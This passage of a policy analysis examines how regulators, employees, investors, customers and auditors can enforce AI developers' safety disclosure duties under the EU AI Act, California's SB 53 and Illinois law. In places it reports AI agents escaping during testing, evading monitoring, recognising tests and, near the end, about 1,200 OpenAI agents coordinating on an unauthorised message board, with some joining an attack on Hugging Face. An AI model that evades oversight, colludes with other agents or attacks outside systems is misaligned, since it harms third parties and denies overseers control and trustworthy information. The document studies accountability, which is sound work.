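The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, so in the spring it still depended on companies to cooperate voluntarily. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but Anthropic had not offered access to its Mythos model after four or five meetings about it.

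The Commission can now demand a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance, and the developer "shall supply" it, according to *Article 91* of the act in the European Commission's official online text.

Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model itself if the documents are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts and require access to the model, including its source code. SB 53 most obviously lacks this power, which lets an evaluator compare a developer's summary with how the model behaves.

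Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to correct a breach or reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn from the EU market.

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer for breaking its duties, ignoring an information request, giving misleading answers, refusing access for an evaluation or disobeying a corrective measure. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any company with more than €500 million in turnover. A company with $20 billion in turnover could owe $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

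The July amendments gave the Office further powers over AI systems (finished products such as chatbots) when the same company makes the product and the underlying model. It can inspect the company's premises and impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. The provisions on models contain no equivalent power of inspection, so if a developer withholds its internal test logs, the Office can fine it but has no express power to search its offices for evidence that it broke the model rules.

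The Office may also have too few staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

### The first requests for information

The Office used Article 91 within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One asked leading developers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content.

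Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, which was a Saturday. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, which is probably right because his firm represents developers before the Office.

The two accounts also leave some doubt about whether the requests were binding. Mondaq calls them legally binding, but Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Under the amended act, a company need not answer a simple request about an AI system, though any answer it gives must be accurate. Article 91, which governs models, has no such exception. A developer that ignored the August requests because of their title would be taking a considerable risk.

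The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that both companies told the Commission privately about the summer's incidents before going public. But in Lisbon in November, the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, said that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press and that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Office sent both companies further questions on 6 November, including how many incidents had occurred and which took place in Europe. Even a regulator with strong powers can therefore have the same trouble as Bonta in establishing a full list of incidents.

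The questions also covered reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since the incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) notes a dispute over whether the act covers a model that escapes during testing. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development". The Commission could argue that this duty would mean little if it began only at release. The exclusion would also be a poor defence for an incident involving a model already on sale in Europe.

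In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies. It had not announced a fine under these rules.

### What outsiders can ask the Office to do

Article 89 gives downstream providers, which are companies that build products on someone else's model, a formal right to complain. A firm that uses a developer's model in its medical software, for example, could complain that the developer had not assessed the model's risks. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* explains that the complaint must be signed and supported by reasons, and that the developer may later see it in the case file. A small firm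 may hesitate to accuse a supplier it depends on. The Office must tell complainants if their complaint is ineligible, but the act doesn't oblige it to investigate an eligible one.

The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Office, has more influence. Under Article 90, it can send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. It can also ask the Commission to demand information the panel needs for its work. Under the act, the Commission "may" respond in both cases, so the panel can't compel it to.

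Individuals have the least power to enforce these duties. The Office's general complaints tool covers AI systems but excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which contain the duties on documentation, risk assessment and incident reports. Someone who notices a missing model report can write to the Office but cannot file a formal complaint. The Office also runs a tool that lets people who work with developers report anonymously.

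Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers asked EU leaders for full enforcement. The signatories warned that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and urged the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and evaluation results.

### Requesting the Commission's documents

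Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, source code, investigations and security interests. They may request only data that is strictly necessary and must delete it when they no longer need it. These rules limit the damage from a leak, but officials may have deleted a document by the time a researcher asks for it.

Article 78 doesn't make every AI Office document secret. Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens and residents a right to request documents that the Commission holds, including those it received from companies. The Commission must answer within 15 working days, a deadline it can extend once. If it refuses, the requester can ask it to reconsider and then sue in the EU's General Court.

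The Commission must refuse to release a document if doing so would undermine commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The regulation's exception for public security has no such override, and the Commission could use that exception to withhold test results that would help someone build a weapon.

EU courts have also made refusals easier by accepting general presumptions of secrecy. An institution normally has to examine each document and explain how releasing it would do harm, but under a presumption it can refuse a whole category at once. In *Commission v EnBW* (2014), an energy company wanted the Commission's file on a cartel of electrical-equipment makers so that it could claim damages. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that the Commission could presume that disclosing the file would harm the equipment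 makers' commercial interests and its own investigations. The requester then has to show that the presumption doesn't apply to a particular document, or that a specific public interest, rather than transparency in general, outweighs the harm.

The Commission would probably claim a similar presumption for its files on OpenAI and Anthropic. It would have a weaker case for a model report that a developer had filed routinely. In *PTC Therapeutics v European Medicines Agency* (2020), a drug company tried to stop the agency from releasing a report on its clinical trial. The Court of Justice allowed the release because the company had not shown specifically how releasing particular passages would harm it. A model report resembles a trial report, since both describe a company's own safety tests of a product. But the medicines agency wanted to publish, whereas a researcher seeking a model report may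 have to overcome objections from both the developer and the Commission.

### Would energy figures get special treatment?

Information about the environment is harder to withhold. Regulation 1367/2006, which applies the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on environmental rights, to EU institutions, requires them to interpret the exceptions to disclosure narrowly for such information. If the information "relates to emissions into the environment", the law treats disclosure as an overriding public interest, even when it would reveal a trade secret. This stronger rule does not apply to the exception for investigations.

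A model's energy consumption probably counts as environmental information, because the regulation's definition lists energy as a factor that can affect the environment. It is less clear that this information relates to emissions. In *Commission v Stichting Greenpeace Nederland* (2016), a case about the weedkiller glyphosate, the Court of Justice held that the emissions rule covers information on foreseeable releases under realistic conditions of use, but not information that merely has some link to emissions.

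Data on exhaust from gas turbines at a data centre would clearly count as emissions information. The link is less direct for grid electricity, because the power station produces the emissions and the amount depends on its fuel. A requester would therefore do better to ask for any carbon-emissions estimate as well as the kilowatt-hours. The developer could plausibly object to releasing the kilowatt-hours on commercial grounds, because anyone who knows roughly how efficient its chips are could work out its training compute from its energy use. That objection would not defeat a request for emissions information.

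All this assumes that the Commission has the figure. A requester can't use either regulation to obtain documentation that the developer has never sent.

### Data centres: collected individually, published in total

The EU already collects related information about the data centres where developers train models. Under the Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023, data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must report each year, unless they are used only for defence or civil protection. The Commission's Delegated Regulation 2024/1364 lists the data that go into a European database, including electricity and water use, the power demand of the computing equipment, and a measure of the servers' capacity.

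These figures don't show how much compute any training run used, because a data centre may serve thousands of customers. But if a single AI developer uses a site, the figures would help an outsider judge whether the developer's claims were plausible.

The public sees only totals and averages for each country and for the EU, which combine data from huge AI clusters with data from banks' server rooms. Part of this secrecy comes from the directive, which requires the database to be public "on an aggregated level". The delegated regulation went further by requiring the Commission and national governments to keep all information about individual data centres confidential.

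This clause may conflict with the Aarhus Convention, which requires authorities to consider the public interest before refusing a request for environmental information. No court is publicly known to have ruled on the clause.

The clause is also hard to reconcile with Article 12 of the directive, which requires governments to make data-centre operators publish much of the same information themselves, except for trade secrets and other legally confidential information. Applying that exception means judging whether each figure is secret, whereas the delegated regulation treats every figure in the database as confidential, including those an operator could safely publish.

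If the Commission cites the clause to refuse a journalist's request for one data centre's electricity use, the journalist could sue over the refusal. Under Article 277 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the journalist could argue that the court should disregard the clause because it violates higher-ranking law. The journalist could also ask the national authority that collected the data. National laws based on a separate EU directive give people a right to environmental information, and governments can't use business secrecy to withhold information on emissions.

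### Why citizens can seldom sue over inaction

The journalist can go to court because the Commission addressed its refusal to them. Someone who wants the Commission to investigate a developer usually can't sue if it declines, because under Article 263 of the same treaty, a person who challenges a decision addressed to somebody else must normally show that it concerns them directly and individually.

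The Court of Justice set a strict test for individual concern in *Plaumann v Commission* (1963). A German importer challenged the Commission's refusal to let Germany lower its duty on clementines. The Court held that the decision did not concern the importer individually, because anyone could import clementines. A claimant has to belong to a group that the decision singles out almost as if it had named its members.

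In *Carvalho v Parliament and Council* (2021), families from Europe, Kenya and Fiji argued that EU climate targets were too weak to protect them and that climate change affected each of them differently. The Court still found that they lacked standing, because otherwise almost anyone could challenge a general law. The result resembles the American rule against generalised grievances, but EU law can exclude even people who have suffered serious harm if many others are in the same position.

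Article 265 allows suits against an EU institution for failing to act, but the claimant must first ask it to act and then wait two months. An individual can sue only over a failure to adopt an act that would be addressed to them or would concern them directly and individually. The Commission would address a demand for a missing model report to the developer, so any other individual would have to show direct and individual concern. The Commission's discretion under the AI Act also makes the case harder, because a court can't order it to use a power it is free not to use.

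A downstream provider might have a slightly better chance, because the AI Act gives it a right to complain. In competition cases, a complainant can obtain a formal rejection and challenge it in court. The AI Act doesn't expressly provide for a formal rejection, so the courts would have to decide whether a letter closing a complaint counts as a decision that the provider can challenge.

### The Ombudsman and national courts

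The European Ombudsman investigates poor administration by EU institutions, free of charge. Someone could complain that the Commission had ignored letters about a missing report, delayed a document request or withheld too much. The Ombudsman can inspect the confidential file, which gives the complainant an independent opinion on documents they can't read. It can also recommend release, but the Commission doesn't have to follow the recommendation.

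Consumer organisations may be able to do more through national courts, because the AI Act is on the list of laws they can enforce under the Representative Actions Directive. An organisation approved by a member state for this purpose can ask a national court to stop a breach that harms or may harm consumers' collective interests. The organisation does not have to prove that any particular consumer lost money, and the court can order the developer to disclose evidence, subject to confidentiality rules.

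This would work best for a duty owed to the public, such as publishing the training-content summary. For a confidential incident report, the organisation would have to explain how the failure to inform the regulator endangered consumers. The developer would also argue that Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on models. The organisation could answer that the legislators probably would not have added the whole act to the directive's list if they had wanted to exclude those rules.

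Competitors might try a similar claim. In *Muñoz v Frumar* (2002), a fruit trader accused a rival of selling grapes under names that broke EU quality standards. The Court of Justice held that traders must be able to enforce those standards against competitors in national courts. An AI developer that pays for careful evaluations could argue that a rival gains an unfair advantage by skipping them, though it would need evidence of what the rival had left out.

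## Can employees, investors or customers enforce the duties indirectly?

Employees, investors and customers have their own claims against a developer under employment, securities and consumer law. Employees can often see records that the developer withholds from others. Investors and customers usually can't, but they may be able to sue if the developer misled them and they lost money. All these claims work better against a developer that has said something false than against one that has failed to file a report.

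### What employees may report

SB 53 added a whistleblower section (reproduced on FindLaw) to California's Labor Code. It protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report the developer if they have reasonable cause to believe, even mistakenly, that it has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk.

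A covered employee may go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. The developer may not punish the employee for this or use a contract to prevent it.

Suppose a safety researcher knows that a model evaded monitoring during a test and that the company left the result out of its transparency report. She can tell the attorney general about the test, and he can then name it in a subpoena. But SB 53 doesn't expressly protect her if she gives the result to a newspaper or The Midas Project, even when the danger is imminent, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out.

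The act would therefore have been little help to Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher who wanted to warn the public. In 2024 he risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

Large frontier developers must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. The developer must update the employee every month on its investigation. Every quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with officers and directors, except those accused in a report. The Institute for Law & AI warns that a company could probably work out who wrote an anonymous report, and that the act doesn't expressly forbid it from trying.

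### Did late amendments gut the protection?

In the San Francisco Public Press article *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) argues that late amendments narrowed who was eligible for protection and weakened the safeguards critics had wanted. The clearest loss was for contractors. An earlier version protected them as well as employees, according to a California Legislature analysis, but the final act doesn't. Developers often hire contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour, so some of the people who know most about a test result missing from a disclosure have no protection under the act.

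The definition of a covered employee is also vague, and might include everyone who works on information security or only a few members of a safety team. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls the definition quite narrow and criticizes the act for lacking a proper time limit for claims.

The best answer to these criticisms is section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, an older law that protects any employee who tells a government agency or a manager about a suspected breach of the law. SB 53 expressly preserves that right. An engineer outside the safety team can therefore flag a missing incident report or a misleading summary. The narrow definition matters mainly when an employee fears a catastrophe but can't identify a broken law. So Winshell's criticism applies more strongly to warnings about danger than to enforcing the disclosure duties.

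### Suing over retaliation

An employee whose employer retaliates can sue for damages, a court order and legal fees, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). The burden of proof favours the employee:

1. The employee must show that the protected report was probably a contributing factor in the punishment. It need not be the only reason.
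2. The developer must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons.

A judge can order temporary relief, such as reinstatement, if there is reasonable cause to believe the developer broke the rules. The judge must also consider whether the employee's punishment would frighten others into silence. The developer can't suspend the order just by appealing.

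A dispute at OpenAI shows why the burden of proof matters. In January 2026, the company fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Under SB 53, if she showed that her complaints contributed to the firing, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired her anyway. But the rule might not protect her, because child-safety concerns alone would probably not count as a catastrophic risk.

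The state can fine an employer only up to $10,000 for retaliation, so the employee's own suit is the bigger deterrent. A suit can also bring hidden test results into court as evidence. But the claim is about the retaliation, and winning it doesn't oblige the developer to publish anything.

Employees' reports to the state are confidential, so outsiders should get their first official information about how employees use these rights from the attorney general's yearly reports, which begin in 2027.

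### Other states and the federal bill

New York and Illinois have general whistleblower laws that protect reports of dangers as well as breaches of the law. In this respect they are broader than SB 53, which protects a warning about a danger only if the danger meets the act's high threshold for a catastrophic risk.

| Law | Who has protection | What they may report |
|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | All employees | Suspected breaches of any law, including SB 53 |
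| California, SB 53 | Covered employees | Breaches of SB 53; dangers from catastrophic risks |
| New York's general law | Current and former employees, and some contractors | Breaches of the law; substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety |
| Illinois's general law | Employees | Breaches of the law; substantial and specific dangers to employees or the public |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Current and former employees, and contractors | Security vulnerabilities; breaches of federal AI law; failures to respond to substantial and specific dangers |

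Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

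The bill would help most with dangers that no law yet forbids. It would help less when an employee knows only that a developer has skipped a California filing, because that breaks state rather than federal law. The employee would have to connect the missing filing to a danger or a security weakness.

### Handing over a trade secret

An employee who reports a test result may have to disclose a trade secret. Federal law (18 U.S.C. 1833(b)) gives people immunity from trade-secret claims when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. The immunity also applies to secrets disclosed in court filings made under seal. It covers contractors and consultants, so it partly fills the gap in SB 53.

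The whistleblower immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or excuse someone who breaks into a system to get the documents. Employees may also have to prove that they qualify for it. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurer sued an employee who had taken boxes of its documents and given them to his lawyer. A federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case at the start because nothing yet showed that he had taken them only to report wrongdoing. An employee who copies one relevant test report is much safer than one who copies a whole server.

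### When silence misleads investors

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Its investors can now bring the same suits as those of any other listed company.

Most of these suits rely on Rule 10b-5, the main anti-fraud rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It forbids misstating a material fact or omitting one needed to keep a statement from being misleading. Investors must also show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly and that the deception caused them a loss.

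A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For an event that may never happen, *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) tells judges to weigh its probability against its likely effect. Suppose a test reveals a 2% chance of an incident that would wipe a quarter off the value of a $2 trillion company:

0.02 × 0.25 × $2 trillion = $10 billion

No fixed figure makes a fact material, but a company would struggle to call that one trivial.

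*Basic* also lets investors sue over a statement they never read, because the price of a widely traded share normally reflects what the company has told the public. The statement need not appear in a financial document. In a 1998 case against the drug maker Carter-Wallace, a federal appeals court held that advertisements in medical journals could support an investor suit. A false claim in a system card might also support one.

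Investors have less recourse under Rule 10b-5 when a company says nothing. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), a company that stored fuel oil hadn't told investors that a new limit on sulphur in shipping fuel could hurt its business. Its shares fell by about 41% after it revealed that customers were using less of its storage. Moab, an investor, argued that SEC rules had required the company to disclose the threat. The Supreme Court unanimously held that "pure omissions" do not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that Moab had relied on, even when another rule requires disclosure, but that half-truths can. To illustrate the difference, the Court compared a child who doesn't mention eating a whole cake with one who admits only to having had dessert.

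Investors can't sue under this part of the rule if a developer never sends California an internal-use summary and says nothing about it. But if the developer tells investors that it complies with SB 53, the missing summary could make that statement false.

Investors would still normally have to describe the fraud in detail before they could demand any internal documents, so their lawyers often depend on former employees for evidence. The SEC can investigate without waiting for a lawsuit. It also pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million, whereas SB 53 offers no such reward.

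### Stricter rules for a public offering

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 sets a much stricter standard for the registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Investors can sue if the statement omits a material fact that securities rules required, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. But SB 53 is not one of those rules, so a missing safety filing matters only if investors needed to know about it.

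The potential damages are far larger than SB 53's fines. Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83 each. If a hidden safety failure came out and the price fell to $60, buyers who still held those shares could claim up to:

($83 − $60) × 980 million ≈ $22.5 billion

Anthropic could reduce that by proving that something else caused part of the price drop. Those buyers have no loss to claim while the price stays above $83.

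People who later bought shares on the exchange may have trouble suing. In *Slack v. Pirani* (2023), the Supreme Court held that investors must show that their own shares came from the misleading registration statement. According to The Tech Portal, holders can sell about 3.6 billion other Anthropic shares early, some of them from the first day. A buyer may be unable to tell whether their shares came from the registration statement or from these holders.

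### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published a 335-page registration statement on 26 October, and 93 of those pages cover risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. In the statement, Anthropic warns that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". It also describes decisions to release models as judgement calls and says it can't guarantee that its safeguards are adequate, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

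In an earlier draft, Anthropic acknowledged that models may recognise when it is testing them, which creates "a significant limitation" on its ability to assess their safety. According to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026), the draft gave no figure for spending on safety research. Anthropic had separately said that safety work used roughly 6% of its research compute in one sampled week in July.

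Investors learned much more about compute spending:

- Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing in 2025 and more than that in the first half of 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.
- Its purchase and lease commitments come to roughly $895.4 billion, according to The Tech Portal. Almost all of that is for computing and infrastructure, and $69.8 billion falls due within a year.
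- It agreed to pay Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036 and SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion over terms running into 2029, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports.

None of the state AI laws would have produced these figures. But the figures are company-wide totals and don't show how much compute went into any one model.

Warnings help protect a company from lawsuits, unless they present something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2023, a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook for warning that outsiders might misuse its users' data when it allegedly knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had already done so. Anthropic reduced the risk of such a lawsuit by citing its recent cybersecurity incidents in the filing.

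Broad promises are harder to sue over than specific claims. On the day of the listing, chief executive Dario Amodei said Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to have confidence that its systems are safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. A court might find that too vague for investors to rely on. It would be much easier to prove false a claim that the company had completed a particular test.

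Shareholders can't simply vote for more disclosure either, because the founders hold 50.1% of the vote and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors.

OpenAI filed its own offering document confidentially in June 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, and there was no sign of a public version by early December. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that he expected the company to be ready to list in 2027, as ПРАЙМ's *Разработчик чат-бота ChatGPT OpenAI готов провести IPO в 2027 году* (2026) reports. OpenAI must publish the document before it starts marketing shares to investors.

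### Customers must have lost something

Customers can sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which the attorney general is using against OpenAI, but only if they lost money or property because of the unfair practice. The state's voters added this requirement for private plaintiffs in 2004 to stop lawyers from suing on behalf of people who had never dealt with the business.

In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), customers bought locks labelled "Made in U.S.A." that contained foreign parts. The locks worked, but the California Supreme Court held that customers had lost money if they relied on the label and would not otherwise have bought the locks. Likewise, a hospital that chose a model because its system card falsely reported a successful security test could ask for its money back, even if nobody had attacked the model.

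Few customers read system cards, though, and someone who never saw a false statement can hardly have bought a subscription because of it. A claim over a missing report is harder still to prove, because the customer would have to show that they would have learned what the report contained and acted differently. They could not show this for a confidential filing, which the developer would have sent only to the state.

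A nonprofit might avoid part of this problem. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that an association had lost money or property when its staff spent time responding to an insurer's policy that threatened its mission. The Midas Project could argue that its staff had similarly spent time responding to a developer's failure to publish a required report, and ask a judge to order publication. Like the attorney general, it could cite the breach of SB 53 as the unlawful practice. The developer would reply that SB 53 reserves its penalties for the attorney general, though the nonprofit would be asking for a report, not a penalty.

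This argument is untested for SB 53 and would work only for reports the public has a right to read. A developer that skips a confidential filing and stays silent about it has less to fear from investors and customers than one that publishes a false report. An employee may be the only person outside management who can tell the state the filing is missing.

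## Can outsiders check a safety report without reading it?

An employee may reveal that a report is missing or false, but nobody can count on one speaking up. Another option is to let a trusted checker or a cryptographic procedure examine the confidential material and give the public only the answer. The value of that answer depends on which of four claims it supports:

1. The report exists.
2. Nobody has altered it since a given date.
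3. The developer ran the tests as the report describes.
4. The report's conclusion follows from the results.

Suppose a developer reports that its model refused all 500 requests for help with a biological weapon, and concludes that the model is safe to release. The report could exist and be unaltered even if the developer had tried only 50. Or it could have tried all 500 but worded them so crudely that the result is weak evidence of what a skilled criminal could get.

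| Way of checking | Report exists | Unaltered | Tests run as described | Conclusion follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public log of filings | Yes | No | No | No |
| Published digital fingerprint | Some file exists | Yes | No | No |
| Test in a secure enclave | Proves a score, not a report | Yes, for the score | Yes, if software can run and score the test | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Proves a result, not a report | Yes, for the result | Yes, for fairly small calculations | No |
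| Third-party audit | Yes | If the auditor keeps a copy or fingerprint | Depends on access | In the auditor's opinion |
| Evaluator inside the company | Yes | If the evaluator keeps a copy or fingerprint | Depends on access | In the evaluator's opinion |

### Illinois's yearly audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires every large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor each year from January 2028. The auditor must be able to see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer has published. The developer can protect its secrets by making the auditor work on its premises and forbidding notes or copies.

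The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the rules on its safety framework, transparency reports and internal-use risk summaries. It must also describe any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls and explain what information the auditor reviewed. The lead auditor signs it.

Only the developer automatically receives the full report. Within 30 days, it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If officials ask for the report, the developer can still redact it. Officials might get the full text through a subpoena or a lawsuit, and the act exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public-records requests.

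This audit would fill some of the gaps in California's law. An auditor could compare a published summary with the test results behind it and notice if the developer had left out a bad result. The public could also tell if a developer had skipped the audit, because no summary would appear on its website.

But the auditor checks whether the developer complies with the act, not whether the model is safe. A developer with a weak framework could pass by following it. The audit also doesn't directly cover the duty to report critical safety incidents, which is in a different section of the act. An auditor might come across an unreported incident while reviewing the framework, but the act doesn't require the auditor to look for one.

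Trade groups objected that the state was demanding audits before anyone had set standards for them. The law firm Akerman, writing before the governor signed the bill, considered the concern substantial because AI safety auditing has no widely recognised certification or licensing. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that a robust group of auditors, including large international accounting firms, was developing. The law covers perhaps a dozen companies, so the shortage of auditors may be easier to fix than the lack of standards.

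### California regulates the auditors

California has taken nearly the opposite approach, with two laws that regulate auditors but don't require any developer to hire one.

Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency must set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in AI risks. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets them accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, but not fees that depend on the result. Each organisation must report yearly on its methods and on relevant changes to its governance and funding, but need not report what it found at any company.

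*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the law a first-in-the-nation framework for independent assessments. One clear reason for developers to use it voluntarily is that if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law counts as relevant evidence, though it doesn't settle the case.

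AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, unregistered auditors may not sell or conduct the audits the bill covers, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the state, which can remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. The auditor gives its report to the company it audited, and the digest mentions no duty to publish the report.

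### How much access an auditor needs

An audit can mean anything from a few weeks of testing to permanent surveillance of a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to distinguish these kinds of audit. Its cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | Main access | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; some internal documents | Hidden training runs; any deliberate concealment |
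| 2 | Months; $1 million or more | Parts of the model's inner workings; samples of test logs; compute records; staff interviews | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and relevant internal messages | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
| 4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records; short-notice inspections of buildings and hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion |

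At level 1, the auditor runs its own tests but mostly takes the company's statements on trust. From level 2 up, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests to check whether the company ran them as described. These checks can expose a company that published only its best results.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and, soon, level 2 for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they thought level 3 might be feasible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if significant investment began soon. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so they have a professional interest in more auditing, but the paper openly describes what each level would miss.

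Illinois doesn't specify a level. Its auditors can see whatever is "reasonably necessary", which could justify repeating a developer's tests, but the act doesn't expressly require that. One auditor might spend months with the model while another mainly reads documents, and both could sign a report that the developer had substantially complied. The requirement to describe the audit's methods should help readers tell the two audits apart, unless the developer redacts too much.

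The penalty for skipping an audit is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A first fine might therefore cost a developer no more than a level 2 audit.

### Who pays the auditor

In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to avoid upsetting the client.

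Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that changed this system for about half of the factories in the study. The researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

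The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much the payment rule mattered by itself. Measuring smoke is also easier than deciding whether an AI model is dangerous. Independence is probably more important for AI, because an auditor has more room to make judgements that please the client.

Some professions question an auditor's independence if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. To stay within 10%, an AI auditor would need at least ten clients, so if only a dozen developers need audits, one firm would have to audit nearly all of them unless it also had other work. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit. They also list other ways to fund audits, including insurers, a regulator's fund and an industry levy, but don't choose between them because there is little evidence on which works best.

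### What METR could and couldn't check at OpenAI

The July attack on Hugging Face led to a rare investigation by outsiders inside a frontier developer. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

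OpenAI gave METR more than 70,000 messages and files that its agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and reasoning. It concluded that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

METR had planned to visit for only two days, but its early reports raised questions about how OpenAI had selected the data and whether the data were complete. OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them a broader set of data. On the last visit, they learned that a term they had thought referred to a project phase was the name of an agent. A reviewer who had received one batch of files and left might never have found that out.

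METR still couldn't check everything:

- OpenAI limited the period under investigation. Earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems and the company's planned fixes were out of scope.
- The data left out a small part of the agents' activity.
- There was too much material to read, so METR relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable.
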